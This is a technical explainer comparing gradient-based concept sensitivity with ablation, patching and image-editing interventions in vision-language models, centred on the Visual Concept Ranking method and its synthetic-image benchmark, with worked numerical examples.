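# Gradient-based concept importance in vision-language models, compared with ablation and causal intervention

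## Concept directions, gradients and interventions

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a photograph of a skin lesion and a question about it, the model may answer "malignant" because of the lesion's colour or border, or because of a pen mark that a dermatologist left beside it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, call such recognisable properties of an image concepts. They measure how much a concept matters to an answer in two main ways. The first is to represent the concept as a direction in the model's internal numbers and compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as those numbers move along that direction. The second is to intervene by removing the concept, adding it, or replacing it with its value on another image, and measure the effect on the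 answer.

A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the rates of change for any number of concepts at once, whereas an intervention needs a new run of the model for each concept on each image. But gradients and interventions can disagree about a concept's importance, even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### From an image to the probability of an answer

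Vision-language models usually have a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes this as the general architecture. A simple example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The connector, a trained matrix, then maps each of these to a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes the resulting visual tokens alongside the text tokens, using the same layers for both.

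LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a contrastive model that maps images and texts to vectors and scores how well they match. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) puts contrastive and text-writing models in separate families. Because CLIP writes no text, an experiment on it bears on matching scores and only indirectly on written answers. The same caution applies to experiments on image classifiers, which output one score per class, and on text-only language models.

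Each layer of the language model adds its output to a running vector at every token position. The value of that vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, and is usually a list of several thousand numbers. The model converts the final activation at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

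Some models receive image features at more than one layer. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) presents an open reproduction of DeepMind's Flamingo that keeps the language model's weights frozen and adds cross-attention modules, through which text positions read image features. Depending on the version, these modules appear at every layer, every second layer or every fourth. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how the original Flamingo compresses image features with a small transformer, then feeds them to selected layers through gated cross-attention blocks. In Qwen3-VL, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026), visual tokens enter at the input, and features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder enter after each of the first three decoder layers. This complicates interventions, because if a researcher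 removes a concept at one layer, image features that enter later can reintroduce it.

Both measures need a single number to explain, the task score. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Long answers get small products simply because they multiply more factors below one. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, therefore average the log-probability over the L tokens of the answer:

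S = (1/L) · Σ log p(token t of the answer)

If "malignant" took two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the score would be about −0.40. A log-probability also shows changes too small to alter the written answer. When Du and colleagues changed an object's colour only in the later visual features of Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, no answers about their photographs changed. On synthetic scenes, however, the later features shifted the log-probability margin between the two colours, an effect that a count of changed answers would have missed. The shift was larger when the main visual tokens came from a degraded image.

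### Fitting a direction to a concept

Networks often represent a concept roughly linearly, meaning that activations on images with the concept lie further along some direction than activations on images without it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) use this to find concept directions in image classifiers. To get a direction for stripes, they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points toward the striped side. For some of their concepts, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

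A regression does the same job where the labels are graded. Janizek and colleagues let a CLIP-type model score how well each image matches a word and then fit those scores y from the activations A by ridge regression, which minimises

‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

They scale the resulting w to length one and call it v. Without the penalty λ, the problem would have no unique solution, because the activations have thousands of dimensions and the image set has only hundreds of images. The simplest method, which needs no fitting, subtracts the mean activation on images without the concept from the mean activation on images with it. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) use such differences of means to steer vision-language models.

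These methods can return quite different vectors for the same concept. Suppose one activation number, a₁, equals the amount of stripes plus the brightness of the image, another, a₂, equals the brightness alone, and striped and plain images are equally bright on average. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ cancels the brightness and leaves the amount of stripes, so a regression that predicts stripes gives the direction (1, −1). The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which the activation moves when stripes appear. If a network's score is a₁ + a₂, one more unit of stripes raises the score by one. The gradient along (1, 0) is also one, but along (1, −1) it is zero, so whether stripes seem to matter to this network depends on which method is used to fit the direction.

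Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals like the brightness in this example distractors. To avoid them, they use the covariance of each activation number with the concept label, which for yes-or-no labels reduces to the difference of means. They compared these covariance vectors with the weights of concept classifiers in VGG16, an older image-classification model, on three datasets where they could switch the concept on and off and so knew the true direction. The covariance vectors were closer to it at all 13 convolutional layers, although the concept classifiers' weights separated the images better. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also uses covariance vectors because they are more robust to noise. However, covariance vectors can include other signals that correlate with the concept. If striped images in the example were also half a unit brighter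 on average, the difference of means would be (1.5, 0.5), which is partly a brightness direction, while the regression would still return (1, −1).

The ridge penalty acts as a dial between the two answers. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this by splitting the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular axes along which the data are uncorrelated. With n examples, the weight that ridge regression puts on a component is

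w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the label and σ² is its variance. At λ = 0 the regression divides by the variance alone, so a component that barely varies can get an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny chance covariance. As λ grows, the denominators become nearly equal and the weights approach the covariances themselves, which is the vector that Pahde and colleagues recommend.

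Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences in Llama-2-7B, a text-only model, using birth years. They fitted directions on 8,000 names, then replaced the component of one name's activation along a direction with the component from another name, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The direction from unpenalised regression predicted birth years best, but swapping along it gave a mean squared error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. The best ridge direction reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction optimised for the swap itself reduced it to 6.4. Increasing the penalty improved the swaps up to a point, then made them less faithful. Being able to predict a concept from a direction is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction. Janizek and colleagues added their penalty for uniqueness and speed, but given these results, it probably also improves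 their directions.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction, and only a few of the strengths z are nonzero for any one token. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is strong.

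### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

With a unit direction v and a task score S in hand, concept sensitivity is the directional derivative:

s = lim (ε → 0) [S(a + εv) − S(a)] / ε = ∇S(a)·v

Here ∇S(a) is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass computes it, and each concept then requires one dot product.

Kim and colleagues introduced this quantity for image classifiers, using the class logit as the score. They summarised it with the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the share of a class's images on which the sensitivity is positive. If moving towards stripes would raise the zebra logit on 83 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score of stripes for zebras is 0.83. Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, so they repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random images,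 and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected. The test guards against meaningless vectors, but it does not remove stripes from any image or activation.

The TCAV score discards the size of each sensitivity, and later methods often average the sensitivities instead. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) derives this average for the last layer of a classifier, where the class score is a linear function, w·a minus a constant. The gradient there is w for every image, so the sensitivity is always w·v and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A photograph of a zebra and a photograph of a blank wall therefore have the same sensitivity to stripes. At earlier layers the gradient varies from image to image, but the formula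 still has no term for how much of the concept an image contains.

The units of s can also be misleading. Because v has length one, s is a rate per unit of activation, and one unit may be a large or a small step for a given concept. For example, the unpenalised birth-year direction in Llama-2-7B had a variance of 0.021, or a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a one-unit step along it is about seven standard deviations long. A large sensitivity along such a direction would describe a change that real inputs almost never produce.

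A high score also does not guarantee that the list of concepts is complete. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that several concepts may each relate mildly to a prediction while the decisive one is missing from the list. Their extreme case is a model that outputs whether an odd number of m independent yes-or-no features are present. Someone who knows all but one of the features can still only guess the output.

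### Ways to intervene

An intervention on activations replaces a with a + Δ and runs the rest of the network on the result. Researchers choose Δ in different ways.

Projection ablation removes everything the activation has along v:

a → a − (a·v)v

The dot product a·v measures how much of the concept is present, and the edit sets it to zero. Batra and colleagues apply this edit at every layer, to the outputs of the attention block, the feed-forward block and the layer as a whole, so that later computation cannot reintroduce the direction. They edit only the text positions, not the image positions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test". A network may hold the same information along other directions too, in which case removing one has little effect even if the network needs the concept. In that paper's experiments on text-only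 sequence models, one direction accounted for the whole loss of accuracy on a parity task. On a bracket-matching task, some early layers of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, required removing several directions.

Zero is also an arbitrary baseline. If a·v is 2 for plain images and 5 for striped ones, projection removes all 5 units from a striped image, although the stripes account for only 3. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the component to a reference value r, such as its average over a dataset.

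*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) writes zero ablation of a sparse autoencoder feature as Δ = −z·d and mean ablation as Δ = (r − z)·d, where z is the feature's strength, r is its mean strength and d is its direction. Zeroing a feature differs from projecting out its direction whenever features overlap. For example, suppose two features have strengths 1 and 3, and their unit directions have a dot product of 0.5. Ignoring the offset and the reconstruction error, zeroing the weaker feature removes 1 unit along its direction, while projection removes 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 units, 1.5 of which come from the other feature.

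Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, a → a + αv, whatever the image already contains. Concept sensitivity describes the effect of this change when α is very small, but in practice people use values large enough to change what the model writes.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value a′ that the same component takes on another input. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which studies text-only models, defines the effect of patching as the task score with the replacement minus the score without it. The replacement is always a value the network produced on a real input, which zero and mean ablation do not guarantee. The birth-year swap of Emneby and colleagues is a narrower version that replaces only the activation's component along v.

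The most direct intervention edits the image and leaves the network unchanged. The causal concept effect is the average change in output when someone adds the concept to the input or removes it, holding all else fixed. Holding all else fixed is the hard part. Du and colleagues recoloured one object at a time from red to blue in 64 photographs, using a mask to confine the edit to that object. They then asked about the edited object and, as a control, about an unedited one. A general drift towards answering "blue" would also show up in the control.

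They also combined image editing with patching by sending the recoloured version to only some of the places where visual features enter the model. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring the main visual tokens changed 65–74% of answers about the edited object, and recolouring the later features changed none. In the original DeepStack model, an earlier design with several entry points, recolouring the main tokens changed 5% of answers and recolouring the later features changed 63%. A concept can evidently be present in features that do not affect the answer to a given question.

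If a model receives the image only at the start, as LLaVA does, replacing every activation at one layer with those from the edited image gives exactly the output for the edited image. The same replacement doesn't do this in OpenFlamingo, because later cross-attention modules still use the features of the original image.

### What the gradient predicts about an intervention

For a small edit, the change in the score is close to the dot product of the edit with the gradient. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

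S(a + Δ) − S(a) ≈ ∇S(a)·Δ

Putting in the projection edit Δ = −(a·v)v gives

change in score ≈ −(a·v)·(∇S(a)·v) = −(a·v)·s

Removing the concept should thus lower the score by roughly the amount present times the sensitivity. That product is gradient times activation. The same substitution works for the other edits:

| Intervention | Edit Δ | First-order change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | αv | α·s |
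| Projection ablation | −(a·v)v | −(a·v)·s |
| Mean ablation along v | (r − a·v)v | (r − a·v)·s |
| Zero ablation of a feature | −z·d | −z·(∇S(a)·d) |
| Swap along v only | (a′·v − a·v)v | (a′·v − a·v)·s |
| Activation patching | a′ − a | (a′ − a)·∇S(a) |

The last row is attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda named. It is attractive because it takes less computation than exact patching. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), exact patching needs one intervention per component and prompt, while attribution patching covers all components with one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

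Sensitivity measures how the output would change if the concept were slightly stronger, while ablation measures how much the concept already present contributes to the output. Even in a linear network the two differ by the factor a·v, so a concept that is absent from an image can have a high sensitivity and an ablation effect of zero. Averaging over images introduces another difference, because the mean of (a·v)·s generally does not equal the mean of a·v times the mean of s. Guo and colleagues call this gap the edit-gradient covariance. It is zero for steering, which applies the same edit to every input.

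### Two concepts, worked through

Suppose two concept directions are perpendicular, and an image's activation is a₁ = 4 along concept 1 and a₂ = 0.1 along concept 2. The network computes a logit z = a₁ + 2a₂ − 1 and answers "yes" with probability sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The task score is the logarithm of that probability. Here z = 3.2, the probability of "yes" is 0.961 and the score is −0.040.

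The score changes with z at the rate 1 − sigmoid(z), which is 0.039. One unit of concept 1 moves z by 1 and one unit of concept 2 moves it by 2, so the sensitivities are 0.039 and 0.078. Setting each activation to zero in turn and recomputing the score gives the exact effect of ablation.

| | Activation | Sensitivity | Linear estimate of ablation | Exact effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
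| Concept 1 | 4 | 0.039 | −0.157 | −1.13 |
| Concept 2 | 0.1 | 0.078 | −0.008 | −0.009 |

The gradient ranks concept 2 first and ablation ranks concept 1 first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of adding a little more of a concept and ablation measures the effect of removing it. Steering by a full unit raises the score by 0.034 along concept 2 and by 0.025 along concept 1. But the answer depends more on concept 1, since removing it lowers z to −0.8 and the probability of "yes" from 96% to 31%.

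The linear estimate ranks the concepts in the same order as ablation, but it is about seven times too small for concept 1 because the score saturates. At a probability of 96%, the score is close to its maximum of zero and nearly flat, so the gradient there barely reflects how steeply the score drops at lower probabilities. On the raw logit, the estimates would be exact, at −4 and −0.2, and the sensitivities would be 1 and 2. Sensitivity would still rank the concepts in the opposite order to ablation, so saturation does not cause that reversal.

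Saturation can also make the estimate too large. Suppose someone patches in the value 3 for concept 2 from another image. Attribution patching predicts a gain of 2.9 × 0.078 = 0.227. The true gain is 0.040, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. Kramár and colleagues describe a related failure in text-only transformers. When an attention weight is on a flat part of its curve in one run and on a steep part in the other, the gradient at the flat end misses the effect of the swap.

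*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the linear estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. It also uses the ratio of this term's size to that of the linear estimate to detect unreliable estimates. A ratio near 1 or above means that the linear estimate may be off by as much as its own size. The ratio is 0.1 for concept 2, where the linear estimate is fine, and 1.9 for concept 1. Adding the term moves the estimate for concept 1 from −0.157 to −0.46, which is still less than half of the true −1.13, because a change of four units is too large for a local expansion around the starting point.

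*SAGE* (2024) instead averages the gradient over several points between the old activation and the new one, a method called integrated gradients. In the example, five points give −1.40 for concept 1 and fifty give −1.16. For a single concept, though, calculating fifty gradients takes far more computation than the one extra run needed for exact ablation.

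## Visual Concept Ranking and its test on synthetic images

People auditing an unfamiliar model rarely start with a single concept to test. To learn why a model calls a skin lesion malignant, they may have to search thousands of words, nearly all of them irrelevant. Running a separate intervention for each word on each image soon becomes impractical.

Janizek and colleagues designed Visual Concept Ranking for this search. The user supplies a vision-language model, a prompt, an answer, a probe set of images and a list of words. The method ranks the words by how strongly their directions raise or lower the log-probability of the answer. The researchers treat the top words as hypotheses, and in their medical experiments they tested several by editing images. The best evidence on how far to trust the ranking itself comes from their tests on models whose dependence on simple shapes and colours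 they could measure.

### From a list of words to concept directions

The first step uses a contrastive model such as OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, instead of human labelling to score how well every word fits every probe image. The scores form a table Y with a row for each of the N images and a column for each of the K words. In the synthetic experiments, the words came from a public list of 10,000 common English words.

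Next, the vision-language model reads each image together with the prompt. Janizek and colleagues record its activation at the last token, where the model is about to write its answer. The result is a matrix A with one row per image. Ridge regression then predicts each column of Y from A. For word k, leaving out the intercept, the solution is

w_k = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹ y_k

and dividing w_k by its length gives the concept direction v_k.

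The matrix in brackets is N by N and doesn't depend on the word, so the computer inverts it once for the whole vocabulary. Every direction is a weighted sum of the same N activations, so 200 probe images give at most 200 independent directions, however long the word list is. Scores for 10,000 words therefore give far fewer than 10,000 separate findings, and many of the scores will be correlated.

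Janizek and colleagues applied the method to the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, using 3,000 words and photographs of fish and golf balls. The top 25 words for fish included "carp", "freshwater" and "aquaculture", but also "syndicate" and "nunavut". Since "syndicate" doesn't describe anything visible in the photographs, it most likely made the list because CLIP happens to score it higher on the fish pictures, and the regression relies only on those scores.

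Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) had earlier fitted directions to CLIP scores for image classifiers in *LG-CAV*, to avoid collecting many example images for every concept. They added 1,000 unlabelled probe images with CLIP scores to ten images with the concept and ten without. They trained each vector so that its cosine similarity to the classifier's features matched CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's description.

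Without further adjustment, CLIP guidance made the concept activation vectors less accurate. On ResNet-18, an older classifier, ordinary vectors distinguished held-out images with a concept from images without it 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the CLIP-guided vectors. Huang and colleagues traced the drop to scale, because CLIP's similarities have a different mean and spread from those inside the classifier. Accuracy rose to 74.9% after they shifted and rescaled the CLIP scores to match, and to 77.5% after they also averaged over several phrasings of each description and gave more weight to reliable probe images.

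Visual Concept Ranking should largely avoid that failure. If someone doubles all the CLIP scores for a word, ridge regression doubles w_k, and the division by length cancels the change. An intercept absorbs any constant shift. Cosine similarity has no fitted scale or intercept to make these corrections. The quality of the labels still matters, because rescaling can't fix the scores for a word that the contrastive model doesn't match to the right images. When Huang and colleagues changed only the contrastive model, accuracy on ResNet-18 ranged from 76.1% to 79.9%.

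### One average gradient for the whole vocabulary

With S, the length-normalised log-probability of the answer, as the task score, Visual Concept Ranking averages each word's concept sensitivity over the probe set. Since v_k is the same for every image, it can come outside the sum:

s̄_k = (1/N) Σ ∇S(a_i)·v_k = ḡ·v_k, where ḡ = (1/N) Σ ∇S(a_i)

The method needs only one averaged gradient, ḡ, and each additional word requires a text embedding, a share of the regression computation and one dot product.

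A full run with 328 skin photographs and one layer took 60 to 90 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Increasing the number of words from 500 to 20,000 added about 8 seconds, or 0.4 milliseconds per word. Most of the time went on loading the model and on the forward and backward passes, which take time in proportion to the number of images. Removing 20,000 directions one at a time on the same photographs would take 6.56 million interventions.

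Some runs also multiply each word's derivative by a weight calculated from variance. The weight can reorder the list, but it can't turn a positive score negative.

Substituting the ridge solution into the average exposes something less obvious:

s̄_k = c·y_k / ‖w_k‖, where c = (AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹Aḡ

The vector c holds one number per probe image and is the same for every word, so a word's score is a weighted sum of its own CLIP labels, with weights that come from the model's activations and gradients. The method's only information about "stripes" is how strongly CLIP associates that word with the probe images. An audit that correlates CLIP labels with the model's outputs also computes a weighted sum of labels, but its weights come from the outputs. The benchmark compares Visual Concept Ranking with this kind of audit, so it tests whether gradients supply better weights than outputs do.

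### What the significance test measures

Some of the 10,000 words will rank highest even if the model uses none of them. To filter out noise, Janizek and colleagues repeat the whole procedure on bootstrap resamples of the probe set, which are sets of the same size drawn from it with replacement. Each resample yields new directions and scores. They then use a t-test to compare each word's mean score across the runs with zero. Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of words, so with 10,000 words the p-value must be below 0.000005 instead of 0.05.

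If m is the mean of a word's scores over R runs and d is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = m / (d/√R) = √R · (m/d)

The ratio m/d describes how stable the score is, and adding runs doesn't systematically change it. The factor √R grows with every run, so the p-value shrinks as resampling continues. Suppose a word's m/d is 0.5. If its scores follow a normal curve, they have the wrong sign in 31% of the runs. With 25 runs, t is 2.5 and p is about 0.02, far above the corrected threshold. With 100 runs and no new images, t is 5 and p is about 0.0000025, which passes.

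The standard deviation over bootstrap resamples already estimates the score's standard error, which is how much the score would vary across new probe sets. Dividing it by √R only measures how precisely the runs estimate the average over resamples of these same images. Under the usual interpretation of a bootstrap, a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.6, and adding runs doesn't lower it.

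With a modest number of runs, the test is still a reasonable screen for words whose sign is stable, but its p-values are a poor guide to the size of a word's effect. In an experiment on chest radiographs, Janizek and colleagues used 25 random splits of 400 images instead of bootstrap resamples. With 25 runs, a word's mean must be about 1.2 standard deviations from zero to pass the corrected threshold, which means its sign is the same in roughly 88% of the runs.

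Comparing scores with zero is also a lenient test. Even an irrelevant word has fixed CLIP labels on a given set of images, so its direction will usually have a small but repeatable overlap with the gradient. A permutation test, which refits the directions to shuffled labels, is stricter because it shows how large a score can get when the labels carry no information about the images.

### Training models on a known rule

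With real photographs nobody knows which features a model uses, so Janizek and colleagues taught models a rule of their own making. They drew images of 224 by 224 pixels that could contain either, both or neither of two features. There were eight such pairs:

- red and green rectangles
- one large ellipse and many small ones
- horizontal and vertical bars
- squares and circles
- empty and filled ellipses
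- striped and solid rectangles
- an ellipse on the left and one on the right
- an ellipse at the top and one at the bottom

For each pair, they made training sets of 200 images labeled "positive" and 200 labeled "negative". They set the correlation between the first feature and the positive label to one of five values from −1 to +1, and gave the second feature the opposite correlation. They then fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B to complete the prompt "This image is" with the right label, changing only the last block of its language model. Ten resampled training sets per setting gave 400 fine-tuned models and, with two features per model, 800 comparisons.

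The test measures the true effect of a feature on 200 new images, 50 for each of the four combinations of the two features. The effect of red, for example, is the mean probability of "positive" on the 100 images with a red rectangle minus the mean on the 100 without one. Because half of the images in each group also contain green, the influence of green cancels. The groups contain different images, not two versions of the same ones, but positions and distractor shapes vary at random, so their influence averages out too. The resulting difference approximates the causal concept effect and doesn't depend on any concept direction.

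The formula that Janizek and colleagues print for building the training sets doesn't give the correlations they state. For a stated correlation ρ it puts the feature into (200/2)·(1 + ρ) of the positive images, which is right, and into (200/2)·(1 − (ρ + 1)/2) of the negative ones. That second count is half of what it should be:

| Stated correlation | Positive images with the feature | Negative images, printed formula | Correlation this gives | Negative images needed |
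|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 150 | 25 | 0.63 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.26 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 50 | 75 | −0.13 | 150 |
| −1 | 0 | 100 | −0.58 | 200 |

This error is probably in the write-up, not the code. In a later experiment with a stated correlation of −0.8, they report the feature in 10% of positive and 90% of negative images, which does give −0.8, whereas the printed formula would put it in only 45% of the negatives. Even if the code contained the error, the main comparison would still hold, because the true effects are measured on the trained models. The correlation in the training data only has to vary enough to produce models that behave differently.

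### How well the scores matched the measured effects

Across all 800 comparisons, the correlation between concept sensitivity and measured effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 within six of the eight pairs, but the method failed for the two position pairs, left/right and top/bottom.

With a correlation of 0.53, a linear fit on the scores explains about 28% of the variation in the effects. The relationship is real but too weak to infer an effect's size from its score. Part of the weakness comes from pooling the pairs, because a unit step may be a large change for colour and a small one for shape. The correlations within pairs avoid this problem and are mostly higher. The 800 points also overstate the amount of evidence, because they come in groups of ten that differ only in how the training data was resampled.

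The sensitivity is measured on the log-probability of "positive", while the measured effect is a difference in probability. This mismatch could have caused trouble, because the log-probability saturates and the average gradient would nearly vanish on a probe set of images that the model confidently calls positive. The balanced images prevent this, because a model that has learned the rule calls about half of them negative, and the slope is steep there. An audit of a real model lacks this safeguard if the model gives the same answer for every image in the probe set.

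For two of the six successful pairs, Janizek and colleagues replaced the words they had expected with words from the top of the ranking. The expected words, "empty" and "filled" for one pair and "striped" and "solid" for the other, weren't significant, so they used "loops" and "spots" for the first pair and "bars" and "cube" for the second. The substitutes make sense, since an empty ellipse looks like a loop. But choosing from 10,000 words after seeing their scores makes agreement easier to get, so the other four pairs are better evidence. In a real audit, a person who checked only whether "striped" was on the list would wrongly conclude that the model ignored stripes.

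The method may have failed on position because CLIP gives poor labels for words such as "left". The regression would then fit a direction to noise, and the gradient along that direction would be uninformative. Alternatively, the labels may be fine and the gradient misleading. Fitting directions to the ellipses' true positions, which are available from the program that drew the images, would distinguish between these explanations. When position matters, Janizek and colleagues recommend saliency maps, which mark the influential regions of an image.

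They repeated the benchmark with the smaller OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, and for both models they also fine-tuned the fourth block from the end instead of the last. The pattern held in all these variants.

### A correlation that did slightly better

For each word, the comparison method computes the correlation over the test images between the CLIP labels and the model's probability of "positive", which requires no gradients or activations. On the balanced images, this baseline matched the true effects slightly better than Visual Concept Ranking did.

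Janizek and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test data, and to the noise that comes with fitting a direction on few images. The noise is surely part of it. But the training and test data were not that similar, because in most settings the features predicted the label during training and were evenly mixed at test time. The even mixing itself is a better explanation. When a feature is present in half of the images and independent of everything else, its correlation with the output is

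effect / (2 × standard deviation of the output)

which is the measured effect up to a scale factor. So on balanced images the baseline is nearly the same calculation as the ground truth, with CLIP's guess about the feature in place of the feature itself. A gradient method could hardly have beaten it there.

Correlational audits of this kind have already been used in medicine. *MONET*, from Su-In Lee's group at the University of Washington, is an image-text model trained on 105,550 dermatological images paired with descriptions from the medical literature. MA-MONET, an auditing method built on it, looks for concepts that accompany a classifier's mistakes. It groups test images by visual similarity, picks out the groups on which the classifier is less accurate than average, and compares each with the most similar group on which the classifier does well. The concepts that MONET detects more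 strongly in the less accurate group become candidate explanations for the errors.

To test the method, the developers trained image classifiers on 500 malignant images that all showed a concept such as crust and 500 benign images that didn't. When they reversed this pattern in the test images, the classifiers' mean area under the ROC curve fell from 0.78 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Over 100 such settings, MA-MONET ranked a planted or accidental confounder first for at least one group of images in 59% of settings and among the top three in 89%. With the general-purpose CLIP in place of MONET, the figures were 27% and 66%, which again shows how much these methods depend on their labels.

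MA-MONET explains a classifier's errors, so it needs the correct diagnosis for every test image and a classifier that makes enough mistakes to study. The baseline in the synthetic benchmark is a simpler version that correlates labels with outputs instead, and its results don't apply to the full method.

### Probe images in which features go together

Features in real image collections are rarely independent. To study the effect of correlated features, Janizek and colleagues built training sets in which the first feature of a pair appeared in every positive image and no negative image, while the second appeared in 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives. A model trained on these images should treat the second feature as evidence for the negative label. In the probe images, the first feature still matched the label perfectly, but the second appeared in 80% of the positives and 20% of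 the negatives.

The test excluded the two position pairs, which the method couldn't handle, and included ten replicates of each of the other six. Visual Concept Ranking gave the second feature a negative score in 92% of these 60 conditions, compared with 18% for the baseline. The baseline mostly indicated that the second feature made "positive" more likely, because in the probe images it co-occurred with the feature that actually did.

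This is the strongest result for gradients in the benchmark, and a small example shows why. In the example, the activation has two numbers, one for each feature, equal to 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The score is twice the first number minus the second, so the second feature's true effect is −1. But in probe images with the proportions above, the second feature's correlation with the score is +0.12, so the baseline gets the sign wrong. Regressing the second feature on both activation numbers gives the direction (0, 1), because the second number alone is enough to predict the feature. The gradient along that direction is −1, which matches the true effect.

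The gradient gets this right only because the direction is right. The difference of means between images with and without the second feature is (0.6, 1), since images with the feature also tend to have the first one. Along that direction, scaled to length one, the gradient is +0.17, which has the wrong sign. The covariance vectors that Pahde and colleagues prefer would therefore fail on this example in the same way as the baseline. Ridge regression moves from the right direction toward the difference of means as its penalty grows, and here the sign flips when λ/n passes 0.8, about three times the variance of each feature. A heavier penalty made swaps along a direction more faithful in Llama-2-7B, up to a point, but it can reverse the sign of a concept when features overlap in the probe set. No penalty is safe in general, so a careful user would check whether the important signs stay the same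 when the penalty changes.

For the 92% figure, the expected sign comes from the design of the training set, not from the effect measured in each model. Because the first feature predicts the label perfectly, a model could rely on it alone and ignore the second, and then neither sign would be correct for the second feature. Janizek and colleagues also correlated the scores with the measured effects, which is the safer comparison.

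In general, whether the baseline gives the right sign depends on which features occur together in the probe images, and observation alone can't determine the effect of an intervention. The baseline works with balanced images, but balancing them requires knowing in advance which features to balance.

### Gradients at the last block

In all the synthetic experiments, Janizek and colleagues took activations and gradients from the output of the last block of the language model, even when they had fine-tuned an earlier one. Only a normalisation step and the matrix that produces the logits come after that point. If u₊ and u₋ are the rows of that matrix for "positive" and "negative", and p is the probability of "positive", then with only those two answers in play the gradient with respect to the normalised activation is

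(1 − p)·(u₊ − u₋)

The gradient's direction is the same for every image and only its length varies. Apart from the normalisation, a concept's score therefore depends on how well the concept's direction lines up with u₊ − u₋. The gradient contains no information about how the model computed the activation from the image. That information can enter the score only through the regression, which identifies the components of the activation that vary with the CLIP labels.

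Visual Concept Ranking can do better than the baseline only to the extent that the last activation still holds the features separately. If the model had discarded everything by the last block except its evidence for one answer over the other, the activations would differ along a single line, and every concept direction would point one way or the other along it. A concept's score would then be positive exactly when its CLIP labels correlated positively with that evidence, so the method would give the same signs as the baseline. The result of 92% against 18% suggests that the last activation did hold the features separately in these models, which were fine-tuned on a simple task with two features. A large model that has condensed a long chain of processing into one word may keep less information about separate features.

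At the last block, the activation at the end of the prompt affects only the next token, because no later attention layer carries it to other positions. If "malignant" takes two tokens, a gradient at that position covers only the first, regardless of length normalisation. The synthetic results avoid this issue because "positive" was a single token.

Gradients taken at earlier blocks would cover more of the model, but agreement may be harder to find there. When Huang and colleagues moved from the last features of ResNet-18 to an intermediate layer, their best vectors still recognised concepts fairly well, with accuracy falling from 77.5% to 71.0%. The average cosine between a concept's vector and the gradient of a class with a related name fell much further, from 0.25 to 0.014. Some of that drop occurs because the intermediate layer has many more dimensions, so unrelated vectors in it are closer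 to perpendicular. Their measure also assumes that the classifier uses a concept when the concept and class have related names, which nobody checked by intervening.

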